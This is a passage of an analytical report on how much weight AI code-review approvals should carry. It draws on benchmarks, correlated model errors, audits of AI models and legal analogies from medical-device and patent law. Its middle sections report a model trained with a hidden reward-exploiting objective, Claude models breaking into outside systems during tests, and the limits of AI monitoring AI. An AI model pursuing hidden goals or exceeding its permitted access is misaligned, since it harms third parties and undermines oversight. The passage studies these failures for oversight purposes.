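These reviewers could run code and the ones in *CR-Bench-v2* could not, but the models, the flaws and the scoring also differed, so running code may not explain their higher scores. To measure what more context adds, a company could test its own reviewer on *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a public set of 350 pull requests. Each comes in three versions: the change alone, the change with the contents of the files, and the full context. The benchmark scores a reviewer against comments that human engineers made at the time, so it rewards agreement with people, who also miss things.

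### Flaws that reviewers described and then approved

Across all nine settings, the three Claude models approved a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the model's comments named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 they named part of it. In these cases the model had found at least part of the problem and decided it didn't matter. Some of those decisions may have been right, given how strict the tests were. AI models judged whether the comments named the defect, and no person checked those judgments.

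Still, a company that stores only "approved" loses this information, much as GitHub did when the Bashi AI engineer approved two changes "with one precondition". For changes that move money, someone could read the comments on an approval before the code goes live. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require a deeper review.

The reasons given for rejections are also worth reading, because counts of catches and false alarms can mislead. Of 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 named the defect that the stronger tests had exposed, but 36 gave an unrelated reason, so some of those catches may have been luck. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, which would count as false alarms, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had.

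### Why a second approval adds less than the first

The payment company might require two AI reviewers to approve its riskiest changes. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how often it catches problems the first one misses.

In the Django test, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches. Haiku at high effort caught 27 of the 55, or about half. Haiku caught five of the 26 that Opus missed, but it would have caught about 13 if its catches had been unrelated to Opus's.

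Suppose again that one patch in six is wrong before review. About 9% of the patches Opus approves are still wrong, and requiring Haiku's approval as well lowers that share only to about 8%. If the two models had missed flaws independently, it would have fallen to about 5%.

The overlap is probably due in part to subtle flaws, which are hard for any reviewer to catch. The models also share a developer and probably much of their training, which may add to the overlap. Some of the shared misses may not be errors. If a test was too strict, two good reviewers would both approve the patch and both appear to have missed a flaw. The overlap in real misses could therefore be smaller than measured.

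Using models from different developers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made highly similar mistakes even across developers. The study covered exam-style questions and job applicant screening, so it is only indirect evidence about code.

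The problem is likely to be worst when a model reviews its own work. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Tests would also miss an error that the author and reviewer share. If the model that wrote the refund code treats Japanese yen as having decimal places, a second copy may well do the same, and its tests will pass because they contain the same mistake.

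Shen and colleagues found a hint of how shared training might mislead a reviewer. They gave Opus only the text of each bug report and asked it to write the official fix. For 38 of 67 reports, it reproduced every line of the fix that it couldn't have copied from the report, so it had almost certainly seen the fix in training. Yet at medium effort it approved 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 27% for bugs whose fix it remembered only in part. It may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered and approved anything that looked similar, or the bugs whose fixes it fully remembered may have been harder to review.

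A legal case involved a much simpler kind of error. The patent attorney Brian Mitchell used one AI tool to draft his proposed claim constructions, which are arguments about what the words of a patent claim mean, and a second to review them. Erroneous citations still reached the district court (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*).

A second approval is worth most when the second reviewer used a method or evidence that the first didn't. A model that only reads a draft has to judge a citation by whether it looks right, and invented citations usually do. Looking up each cited case takes very little judgment and adds more than asking for another opinion. Similarly, the payment company would learn more about its rounding from one test refund in yen than from a second model reading the same lines.

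### Running the same reviewer again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same reviewer again, but this helps only if the reviewer's mistakes vary from one run to the next. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and its verdict matched the first one every time. The sample is small, so up to 16% of its verdicts could still change on a second run. But if Opus really is this consistent, the company would learn almost nothing new from a repeat review.

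Models doing other kinds of work are not always so consistent. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents 25 banking tasks, eight times each. In its best result, the most consistent model completed eight tasks every time, 12 some of the time and five never. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 computer tasks five times each, and the model fully completed 42 every time, two some of the time and six never.

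*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%. The drop would be smaller on typical easy questions, because the researchers chose ones that some model had already got wrong.

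If each try were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, much less than the 86% here. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved images, which matters less for reading code than for checking how a payment screen looks.

Repeating a review helps less when the reviewer's mistakes cluster on the same flaws. If a reviewer catches a certain rounding error half the time, at random, then three runs will catch it 87.5% of the time, provided that one rejection is enough to reject the change. If the reviewer never notices the error, more runs won't help. Repetition can also increase false alarms. A reviewer that rejects 6% of sound changes at random on each run will reject about 17% of them over three runs. The company can find out whether its reviewer's misses are random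 or consistent by submitting each of its planted flaws several times.

### AI agents that audit other models

Auditing an AI model for hidden faults is harder than reviewing code, because the auditor has no failing test to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. They asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

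Later that year, Bricken, Wang and colleagues set an AI agent the same puzzle in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single investigation found the underlying cause 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Repetition helped here, probably because separate investigations tried different ideas, whereas Opus reached the same verdict on the same patch every time. Today's models would probably do better. The puzzle always contains a fault, so the score does not measure how often an agent would report a hidden goal in a sound model.

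An investigation by Anthropic shows another way a review can be too shallow. Some of its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used an AI agent to search for the affected tests, scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents.

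The agent's search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

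The fourth incident wasn't among the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have found it. The wider search did find it, but still relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct in those models, this search could have missed it too.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

People still lead the most important reviews of AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Three people at METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report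 and did not have the access that METR's staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

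The internal version of the report included a few pages of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, and without running any tests or interviewing anyone, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but its review is weak independent evidence about whether Claude models are safe.

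METR (2026) reached a similar result in an earlier review of Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

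METR later reviewed the August report's research section with far more access and agreed that the risk was low. A log of verdicts alone would show three identical approvals, so anyone relying on these reviews also needs the reasons. In one case the reviewers found the company's evidence inadequate, and in another they were reassured mainly by the limits of models that keep improving.

### Rules that these measurements can support

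The payment company has enough evidence to stop treating one AI approval as a sufficient check on code that moves money. In every setting that Shen and colleagues tested, the AI reviewer approved at least 45% of the wrong patches. Even with the doubtful patches excluded, Opus at high effort approved 8 of 23 wrong patches.

The company can also give less weight to an approval when the log shows no reasoning and no tests. The registered comparison of low and high effort supports this for Opus, although it can't separate the effect of thinking from that of testing. The case for discounting a second AI approval is weaker, because the clearest figures come from one pair of models by one developer. The company could still reasonably require the second reviewer to show that it did something the first did not.

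The company should not copy these detection rates into its policy. All of Shen and colleagues' patches come from Django, as do 63 of the 174 bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*, and payment code fails in different ways. The company will have to plant flaws in its own code, measure how many the reviewer catches, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the model's instructions. It can't use its record of reverted changes instead, because engineers revert only the changes whose flaws they notice.

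Companies that rely on audits of AI models have less evidence to judge those audits by. Researchers can count how often an agent finds a goal they planted, but nobody knows how many unplanted goals it misses. Until someone can estimate that, a clean audit by an AI agent is a reason to check what it didn't cover, but only a weak reason to remove any other safeguard.

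## Setting the weight of an approval by its depth

Once the payment company has measured how often each kind of review catches flaws, it can work out how likely an approved change is to be flawed and whether to pay someone to check it again. That decision depends at least as much on what a flaw would cost as on how deep the review was. American law gives some deeper approvals more force, but the courts' reasons have little to do with how many hours the review took. Most software companies that let an AI approve changes on its own sort those changes by how much harm they could do and give little attention to review depth.

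### How many approved changes are still flawed

Three numbers determine how many approved changes are still flawed: the share flawed before review (*f*), the detection rate (*d*), and the false-alarm rate (*a*), which is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. As shares of everything submitted, the reviewer approves *f*(1 − *d*) that is flawed and (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) that is sound. The share of approved changes that are flawed, *r*, is therefore:

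*r* = *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound ones and approves the other 855. A light review that catches 40% of the flawed changes also approves the remaining 60, so 6.6% of its 915 approvals are flawed. A deep review that catches 90% approves only 10 flawed changes, or 1.2% of its 865 approvals.

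A 5% false-alarm rate hardly affects these results, but a higher rate can make an approval worthless. A reviewer that rejects 40% of all changes at random catches 40% of flaws, just like the light review, but 10% of the changes it approves are flawed, the same share as before review. An approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*), where *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate. This factor is about 0.63 for the light review, 0.11 for the deep one and exactly 1 for the random one. A company that quotes a reviewer's detection rate should therefore also give its false-alarm rate.

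### When to pay for another review

Suppose a person can review an approved change again for $100 and would find 70% of the flaws that remain. If a flaw would cost *L* dollars, the extra review saves 0.7 × *r* × *L* dollars on average, so it pays for itself when *L* is more than 100/(0.7 × *r*).

| Flawed before review | AI review | Approved changes still flawed | Human review pays if a flaw costs more than |
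|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | $1,430 |
| 10% | Light (finds 40%) | 6.6% | $2,180 |
| 10% | Deep (finds 90%) | 1.2% | $12,360 |
| 1% | Light (finds 40%) | 0.6% | $22,540 |
| 1% | Deep (finds 90%) | 0.1% | $134,500 |

If 10% of changes are flawed before review, an approved change is nearly six times as likely to still be flawed after the light review as after the deep one. But if a flaw in the deeply reviewed change would do six times as much harm, the expected harm from the two approvals is about the same.

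This can reverse the obvious answer about the payment company's two changes. Suppose the 30-second review of the refund change was light and the two-hour review of the retry change was deep. A rounding error in the refund change would cost $1,400 in corrections and complaints, while a bug in the retry change that charged customers twice would cost $20,000. A second look would save about $64 on average for the refund change and about $162 for the retry change, so only the retry change justifies spending $100 on one. The refund change is still much more likely to be flawed, but a person's time before release is better spent on the retry change.

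The estimate of *L* has to include rare disasters. If one rounding flaw in 100 led to a $1 million penalty, that alone would add $10,000 to the average cost, and a person would then need to review the refund change.

The 90% detection rate is also much better than anything in the Django test. In that test, where one patch in six was flawed before review, raising Opus from low to high effort moves the break-even cost only from about $1,140 to $1,630. The cost of a flaw can vary a thousandfold between a typo on a help page and an error in card charges. At the detection rates measured so far, the cost of a flaw will therefore determine most decisions, and review depth will matter only when that cost is in the middle of the range.

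The 70% figure for the human reviewer may also be too high, because the AI has already removed many of the easy flaws and people get tired. Vercel found that humans approved 18% of changes in under five minutes before it automated anything. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that after the volume of code rose by about 30%, the time people spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or fell. If a hurried person finds only 20% of the remaining flaws, the break-even cost rises to about $7,630 after the light review and $43,250 after the deep one. Above those amounts, a human review is still worth having, but it will miss most of the remaining flaws.

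### What a second AI review adds

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, and a change needs both approvals. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of flaws. If they miss exactly the same flaws, they both miss 40%.

If 10% of changes are flawed before review and the false-alarm rate is 5%, 4.5% of the changes approved by a single review are flawed. An independent second review lowers that to 1.9%. If the second reviewer instead misses every flaw the first missed but raises its own false alarms, the share rises slightly to 4.7%, because the second review removes only sound changes from the approved set.

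The company should therefore credit the second reviewer only with the share of the flaws the first one missed that it catches. That share would be 60% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but it was 19% for the Opus and Haiku pair in the Django test. The company can easily measure it by giving the second reviewer the planted flaws that the first one missed.

After one AI review, human review is worth paying for if a flaw would cost more than about $3,200. A second AI reviewer that catches 19% of the remaining flaws raises that threshold to about $3,700, but a company that assumed the two reviews were independent would calculate $7,400. It would then release every change where a flaw would cost between $3,700 and $7,400 without human review, even though the review would be worth its cost.

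A second AI review may still be worth running because it costs only a dollar. Although it catches only 19% of the remaining flaws, it pays for itself once a flaw would cost about $120. But its approval should carry little weight when the company decides whether a person can skip reviewing the change.

### Twenty hours and 1,200 hours

United States law gives different legal force to two official reviews of medical devices, one much deeper than the other. A 1976 statute created these reviews as the two main routes to market for new high-risk devices. Under premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the device is safe and effective. Under the shorter route, known as 510(k), the FDA checks whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one that was already on the market or had never needed approval. In the 1980s, premarket approval took an average of 1,200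 hours per application, while 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours.

In 1982 the device maker Medtronic used the short route for a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued under Florida law. Medtronic argued that the 1976 statute blocked her claims because it forbids states to impose device requirements that differ from federal ones.

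In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let a patient's claim that her pacemaker lead was defectively designed go ahead. The Court agreed with the lower court that the FDA's short review route for devices similar to those already on the market is "focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety. If the older device was dangerous, the new one could be equally dangerous and still pass. An AI reviewer that approves new code because it resembles code already in the program makes the same kind of comparison, and lets through any flaw the two share.

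*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court held that because this device had gone through premarket approval, the statute barred common-law claims that challenged its safety or effectiveness. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review", and that the manufacturer must then make the device almost exactly as its approved application describes. He added that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped.

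The deeper review took sixty times as long, but the Court based its decision on which question the FDA had answered and whether the answer bound the manufacturer to a particular design. By that reasoning, 1,200 hours spent on equivalence would still not have blocked Lohr's claim. Likewise, if an AI reviewer spends two hours on code style, that time should add no weight to its approval as evidence that refunds round correctly.

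The two cases give weaker support for grading by detection rate because nobody in them measured how many unsafe devices got through each route. The FDA can also grant premarket approval to a risky device if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A patient hurt by a design defect that the FDA missed in its 1,200-hour review cannot sue over the design, though under *Lohr* patients may still sue when a manufacturer broke federal requirements. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away so much of patients' right to sue without saying so.

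Premarket approval, the deep route, also stayed rare because the FDA could not keep up with the reviews. By 1983, about 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 new high-risk devices had reached the market through the shorter 510(k) route. In 2005, the agency cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave 32 premarket approval. A company whose deep AI review is slow could likewise end up with most of its approvals coming from its light review.

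The FDA at least labeled its light review honestly. It told Medtronic that its letter did "not in any way denote official FDA approval" and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading.

### *Skidmore* after *Loper Bright*

Device law has two fixed levels, but under *Skidmore* a court can give an agency's interpretation anything from a great deal of weight to almost none. *Skidmore*'s future has been uncertain since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the stronger *Chevron* doctrine in 2024. The Supreme Court told judges to find the single best reading of a statute themselves, but it also cited *Skidmore* with approval and spoke of the "respect" courts have historically given agencies' views.

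Appeal courts disagree about how much deference an agency's interpretation should still receive. McGinnis and Pillari report that the Ninth Circuit still describes deference as ranging from "great respect to near indifference", and that it has given weight to an immigration board's interpretation because the board was thorough, consistent and relatively expert. The Fifth Circuit reasons that an agency's interpretation needs no deference if it is the best one and deserves none if it isn't.

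The Fifth Circuit's argument is good when the judge can work out the best reading unaided. It doesn't apply to someone who has to rely on an approval without being able to check the work. An auditor with one week to review 4,000 approved changes can't determine which are sound without relying on the approvals.

Some lawyers favour a position in between. Federal Tax Procedure's *Comments on Highly Recommended Article Extending Skidmore "Deference" Approved in Loper Bright* (2026) praises an article by Mitchell Zaic, who would use *Skidmore* only as a tiebreaker. The law professor Michael Kagan, in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End*, expects that settling the question will take several more years and probably another Supreme Court decision. A pending criminal sentencing case could affect the outcome. According to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing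 Case Upend Loper Bright?*, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that telling trial courts to defer to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of its guidelines could put a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, but his colleagues seemed less concerned.

Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, argue that the *Skidmore* rule now has a central role, but a count of lower-court decisions suggests a smaller one. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 decisions from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. In 49 of them, the court had to find the best reading of an ambiguous term that did not itself leave the choice to the agency. Courts considered any *Skidmore* factor in only 15 of those 49. Agencies won eight of the 15 (53%), compared with 27 of the 49 overall (55%).

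So *Skidmore* made little visible difference to who won, but this doesn't show that thoroughness is irrelevant. There were only fifteen cases, and courts chose when to bring up the factors. A few courts used them against the agency, for example because it had departed from its own past practice. Goodwin and Holm also did not sort the cases by how thorough the agency had been, so their results can't show whether deeper work earned more weight.

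### A few tiers or a sliding score

An approval system could sort reviews into a few named tiers, as device law does and as Lichtman and Lemley's gold-plated patents would, or it could score every approval and increase its weight smoothly with the score.

McGinnis and Pillari call the deferential version of *Skidmore* "inherently unworkable" because the weight comes from a subjective balancing of factors and nobody can predict the result well enough to rely on it. A company could avoid the subjectivity by calculating a score for AI reviews from planted flaws. The score would still suggest more precision than the company has, because a test with 60 planted flaws can't reliably distinguish a score of 78 from one of 82.

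Tiers discard some information. Suppose the payment company's middle tier covers detection rates from 40% up to 70%, and the company treats every review in that tier as if it found only 40% of flaws. When a review finds 69%, 3.5% of the changes it approves are flawed, but the company assumes 6.6%. It then pays for an unneeded human review whenever a flaw would cost between $2,180 and about $4,080. This loss is modest, and in return the tiers are easy for every engineer to remember.

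Tiers are better for deciding what an approval permits, because there are only a few options: release the change, send it to a person, or hold it. A score is better for choosing what to recheck. The company's auditor could multiply each change's estimated chance of a flaw by the harm that flaw would cause, sort the changes by the result, and start with the highest. Small errors in the score would then affect only the order of rechecking.

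The company should measure its reviewers before it sets the boundaries between tiers. No setting in the Django test caught more than 55% of the flaws, so a company with similar results would have no reviews to put in a top tier reserved for those that catch 90%. To show with 95% confidence that a review catches at least 90% of flaws, the company would need to plant at least 29, and the review would have to find them all.

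### Teams that let an AI approval stand alone

Many AI review tools only comment on changes. An engineer writing for USENIX describes an assistant that flags risky changes, suggests tests and adds notes to release logs. Such comments can influence whoever approves a change, but they don't cause it to ship on their own.

Other companies let the AI's approval replace a person's. Vercel and Intercom do so for part of their code. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI that is the only reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes. At Ona, which sells AI coding tools, a change must meet six criteria to qualify for AI approval (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). The consultancy Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a client's team that made an AI approval sufficient for most changes.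 The policy was less than a week old at the time, and the post's author was more worried than excited, partly because engineers learn a system by reviewing colleagues' code. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a system at the messaging company Customer.io that approves over 60% of changes.

The policies differ a good deal, as a ten-line change to how refunds round would show.

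| Team | When an AI approval is enough | What people still do | The refund change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | A classifier labels the change low-risk | Review high-risk changes | Needs a person, because it affects payments |
| Intercom | The change is small and passes the agent's checks | Watch their own changes go live | Small enough for AI approval |
| Ona | Under 1,000 changed lines, none of them in five sensitive areas | Click the button that merges the change | Meets all six criteria |
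| Atomic Object's client | The change does not affect data models or interfaces with other programs | Review anything the author wants reviewed | The author decides |
| Customer.io | The evidence of safety is strong enough for the change's complexity and risk | Review critical changes | Depends partly on tests and safeguards |

Nearly all of these rules concern what the change affects and how big it is. Customer.io comes closest to grading by evidence. Its system first measures a change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change affects a risky area such as security, and then accounts for tests, rollback plans and other safeguards. Routine changes need only basic evidence, and the requirement rises with complexity. But much of that evidence comes with the change, so the rule mostly measures the author's work rather than how thoroughly the AI reviewed it.

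Ona's agent runs the code for every change it reviews, whereas Vercel's classifier rates how much harm a change could do. The classifier outputs quoted lines, a reason and a risk level, but no list of bugs, so its detection rate in the formula could be close to zero. Its approval means that a flaw would probably do little harm, without implying that anyone looked for one.

That can still be a sensible policy. Engineers later reverted two of the 513 low-risk Vercel changes that people did review, or 0.39%. If that were the true flaw rate, a $100 human review that found 70% of flaws would pay for itself only if a flaw cost more than about $36,600. Even if there were ten times as many flaws as reverts, the break-even cost would be about $3,660 per flaw, which is a lot for a change in styling or documentation. Classifying by risk works here because both the flaw rate and the cost of a flaw are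 low.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every change while engineers carried on as before, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier's instructions. In the second, Vercel made the labels and reasons visible and added a link for reporting mistakes. In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes itself. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate rose above three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks tripled, or if the team came to oppose the experiment.

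Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review. If those changes had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, there would be about a 7% chance of no reverts, so the two groups may well be equally good. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they probably picked the ones they were less sure about.

The best result may be the improvement in how risky changes were reviewed. Reviewers had fewer changes to read, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the new warning labels may have prompted some of those concerns. People still missed problems, and the one rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked high-risk and a person had approved.

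Ona's published results are about speed. The median wait for a first approval fell from two hours and 49 minutes to under four minutes, and merged changes roughly tripled. Stark gives no figures for flaws, so nobody outside Ona can tell whether the approvals deserved their weight. He calls the human who merges each change the "trust anchor", but he also says engineers now merge straight after approval because they still have the change in mind. This suggests that the person merging is often the author, and so not an independent check. Ona does account for differences between reviewers in one respect, by treating a swap of the AI model as a material change that needs approval from the head of engineering.

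Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that varies review depth with the size and security sensitivity of a change. Two agents review a change of up to ten lines, at an average cost of 20 cents. Four review a change of up to 100 lines, for 67 cents. Seven or more review larger changes and any that involve security-sensitive files, for $1.68. All three levels produce the same "approved" verdict. The ten-line refund change would get the lightest review unless its file looked security-related, even though a wrong refund can be expensive. Cloudflare does not treat the system as a replacement for human review, and says the system has trouble identifying how a change affects other systems.

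Saving money on small changes is a weak reason for reviewing them lightly. If 10% of changes had flaws, and Cloudflare's lightest review found 40% of them while its fullest found 90%, the fullest review's extra $1.48 would pay for itself once a missed flaw cost about $30. Cloudflare has not published detection rates, so the real figure could be very different. Those rates would help a company choose between the levels more than the number of agents does.

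### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom has published the most striking numbers in favour of AI approval. Its engineers reverted 0.53% of backend changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people. For the frontend, the part that users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom takes this as a sign that its AI reviewer holds code to at least as high a standard as people did.

But the comparison groups changes by author, not by reviewer. More than 93% of Intercom's changes came from AI agents, while the system approved only about 19% of all changes without a person. Even if all of those came from agents, about four in five agent-driven changes did not go through on AI approval alone. Human reviewers may therefore deserve much of the credit for the low revert rate.

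The changes that people still write themselves are also a small and probably unusual group. Suppose easy changes have a revert rate of 0.3% and hard ones 6%, whoever writes or reviews them. If 96% of the AI's changes are easy and 90% of the human ones are hard, the overall rates are 0.5% and 5.4%. These are almost exactly Intercom's backend figures, but in this example the gap comes entirely from how hard the changes are.

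Intercom's own pilot comes closer to addressing the right question. Its AI approved over 100 changes and engineers reverted none of them, but with so few changes the true revert rate could still be about 3%. A proper test would take only changes that qualify for AI approval and randomly assign each one to the AI or a human reviewer. Someone who doesn't know who reviewed each change would then look for flaws in both groups, instead of counting reverts.

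## Who may overturn an approval, and on what showing

A support agent at the payment company forwards a complaint that a refund came out two cents short, and the company has no rule for handling it. A rule for challenging approvals has to settle who may bring a challenge, what they must show before anyone reopens the approval, who then carries the burden of proof, what standard applies, and how much of the review record the challenger may see. Review depth could affect all five but should change only some of them.

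### Three ways to challenge a patent

American law offers three main ways to challenge a granted patent.

| | Reexamination | Inter partes review | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | Anyone | Anyone but the owner, within time limits | Usually someone accused of infringing |
| What starts it | A "substantial new question" | A reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, and the director's consent | A lawsuit |
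| Challenger's part after that | Very little | Argues the case against the owner | Argues the case against the owner |
| Evidence | Earlier patents and publications | Earlier patents and publications | Anything relevant, including products on sale |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |

To start a reexamination, a challenger must raise a question about the patent that the office has not already decided. The office took up more than 95% of the requests filed from 2015 to 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Squires Helps Patent Owners Again With Latest Challenge Tweak* (2026). The test may still have been useful, because challengers pay to file and it may have deterred those with weaker requests. Until 5 April 2026, the office heard only from the challenger before deciding. The owner can now first file a 30-page brief arguing that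 the request raises no substantial new question, so the rate will probably fall.

A company could use the same test for code. It would automatically make deeper reviews harder to reopen, because they answer more questions and fewer later complaints would raise a new one. The two-hour review of the retry code included 18 trials with declined cards, so a vague worry about declined cards would not reopen it. The 30-second review of the refund change answered almost no questions, so nearly any specific complaint about refunds would count as new.

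Judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board conduct inter partes review. The patent office estimates that a petition takes 120 hours to prepare. The challenger then has to show only that the claim is more likely invalid than valid. The office used the same standard when it granted the patent (Federal Register, *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, 2025). A challenge that fails in court can therefore succeed at the Board on the same evidence. In the earlier example of a catalogue that the examiner had already read, the probability of invalidity was 63%, which falls short of a 75% standard but meets the Board's.

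The office's director can also refuse a review for reasons unrelated to the strength of the challenge. In 2025 the office began to presume that the owner of a patent at least six years old had "settled expectations" that nobody would challenge it. IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* describes a petition that failed because the patent had been in force for more than 13 years. The share of petitions that led to a review fell from about 68% in 2024 to under 40%. Investors may well value that certainty, but it depends on the patent's age rather than on how well anyone examined the patent.

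The director has since become less strict. In *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, Squires and Duffy (2026) report that he refused 15% of petitions on such grounds in September 2026, down from about 60% in June 2025, and say that challengers have adapted to the new policy. From 16 November, Board judges again decide whether a petition's arguments are strong enough to start a review, and a new panel takes over once the review starts.

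Changing panels is a good idea for AI approvals too, because whoever decides that a complaint merits review has already formed a view of it. The original AI reviewer is an even worse judge of the complaint, since in the Django test Opus gave the same verdict every time it repeated a review.

### A bar on second challenges

In October 2025 the patent office proposed to refuse inter partes review of any claim that had already survived certain challenges in court, at the International Trade Commission or at the office itself. In its notice, the office gives the hypothetical example of a claim that 70% of experienced practitioners think was rightly granted. If every challenger gets a fresh decision, the claim's chance of surviving two challenges is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and its chance of surviving three is 34%. The office concludes that even very strong patents depend on a presumption of validity.

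This calculation is a good argument against letting people ask the same question until they get a different answer. If an AI reviewer's verdicts varied at random, an engineer who disliked a change could rerun the reviewer until it objected. But the calculation treats each challenge as another vote on the same evidence. If the second challenger has found a catalogue that nobody had seen, the patent should be less likely to survive.

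The proposed bar applies if the claim survived an earlier case, regardless of what evidence that case considered. It also gives some court decisions too much weight. A court that upholds a patent may have found only that the challenger lacked clear and convincing evidence. If that standard means 75%, a claim with a 70% chance of being invalid survives in court. The bar would then block a challenge before the Board, where 70% would be enough to defeat the claim. Challengers could still go to court or request a reexamination, and the proposal allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

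Supporters of the proposal stress the burden on patent owners. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from an advocacy group for stronger patent rights, says that 35% of petitions target a patent already challenged in an earlier petition. An owner who defeats one challenger gets no protection against the next. Unified Patents' *NPRM News and Views* reports that 97% of all public comments, and 90% of the unique ones, opposed the proposal. Unified Patents is a membership organisation that works against weak patent claims, and its count reflects who chose to comment more than whether the proposal is sound.

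The USPTO sent a final version of the rule to the White House for review on 22 July 2026 without publishing the text, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO’s Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports dozens of meetings with groups for and against it. The rule was still not final on 15 October, when *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) described a supporter urging the administration to finish it.

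### No presumption outside the recorded scope

An approval should carry weight against a challenge only on questions that a competent reviewer has already considered. On any other question, the challenger should not have to overcome a presumption in the approval's favor, however deep the rest of the review was. Gugliuzza would limit deference to patents in much the same way.

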